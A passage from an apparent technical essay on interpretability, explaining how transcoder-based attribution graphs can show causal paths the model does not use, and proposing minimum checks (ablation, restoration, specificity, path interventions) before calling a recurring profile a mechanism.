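An attribution graph with transcoder features describes a substitute for the model's MLPs, so a path in the graph may not exist in the model. In the worked example, the MLP wrote (4, −1) and contributed 1.8 to the logit. If a transcoder reconstructed this as (3, 0), its features would contribute 1.2 and the reconstruction error 0.6. These still sum to 1.8, but the features would leave a third of the MLP's contribution unexplained. In Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced back from the logit stops when it reaches one.

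Even a perfect reconstruction of an MLP's output wouldn't show that a high score marks a cause. Suppose the MLP copies a value $x$ from the stream, and another value $y$ equals $x$ throughout the transcoder's training data. The transcoder could learn to copy $y$ instead. On ordinary prompts, the MLP and the transcoder would have the same output, but the graph would show a path from $y$ that the model doesn't use. If we changed $y$ from 3 to 5 and left $x$ at 3, the transcoder's output would rise to 5 and the MLP's would stay at 3.

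This is why Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by changing features in the original model. They compare the corrected substitute model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point but can be far off elsewhere. Agreement between the substitute and the original under small changes is therefore weaker evidence about large changes.

Seeing the same path in many responses doesn't rule out this kind of error, because the same transcoder produced all the graphs. If it learned to read $y$, the false path will recur every time. Training a second transcoder from a different random start would be more informative, as would looking for the same connection between the model's own neurons and heads.

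The problem affects transformers trained so that most of their weights are zero, as well as transcoders. Circuits extracted from these transformers can be small and easy to interpret but still misrepresent the models' computation, according to work by Drori that Turner and colleagues cite.

### Minimum checks for a recurring mechanism

A recurring profile may help predict errors or sort responses whatever its cause. It seems reasonable to call it a recurring mechanism only if it meets at least the following requirements.

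1. The profile recurs in new, differently worded prompts, and more often than in shuffled data. The result should survive a slightly longer or shorter profile, since small changes can move components across the cutoff.
2. Removing its main components together changes the output in the expected way in most of the new responses. Removing them one at a time isn't enough, because of redundancy. The effect should also be larger than for random groups with similar total scores, and should appear with at least two kinds of replacement, such as the mean and a counterfactual.
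3. Restoring only those components brings back a good part of the behaviour, with a faithfulness near 1 and not far above it. If it doesn't, they may be necessary but are not the whole mechanism.
4. The same intervention has much less effect on responses without the profile. Otherwise the components may be doing general work that every prediction needs.
5. If the claim includes a path, changing an early step in the original model changes the later steps as the path predicts, and blocking the later steps removes most of the effect on the output. With a transcoder, one should also report how much of the attribution goes to reconstruction error.
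6. If the claim is that the mechanism helps the model, removing it makes correct answers less likely on average.

For a long response, one would run these tests at a few chosen tokens with the text held fixed, to measure the effect on one prediction. Then, in a sample of cases, one would let the model continue from the altered state to see whether the effect lasts or the model recovers in later tokens.
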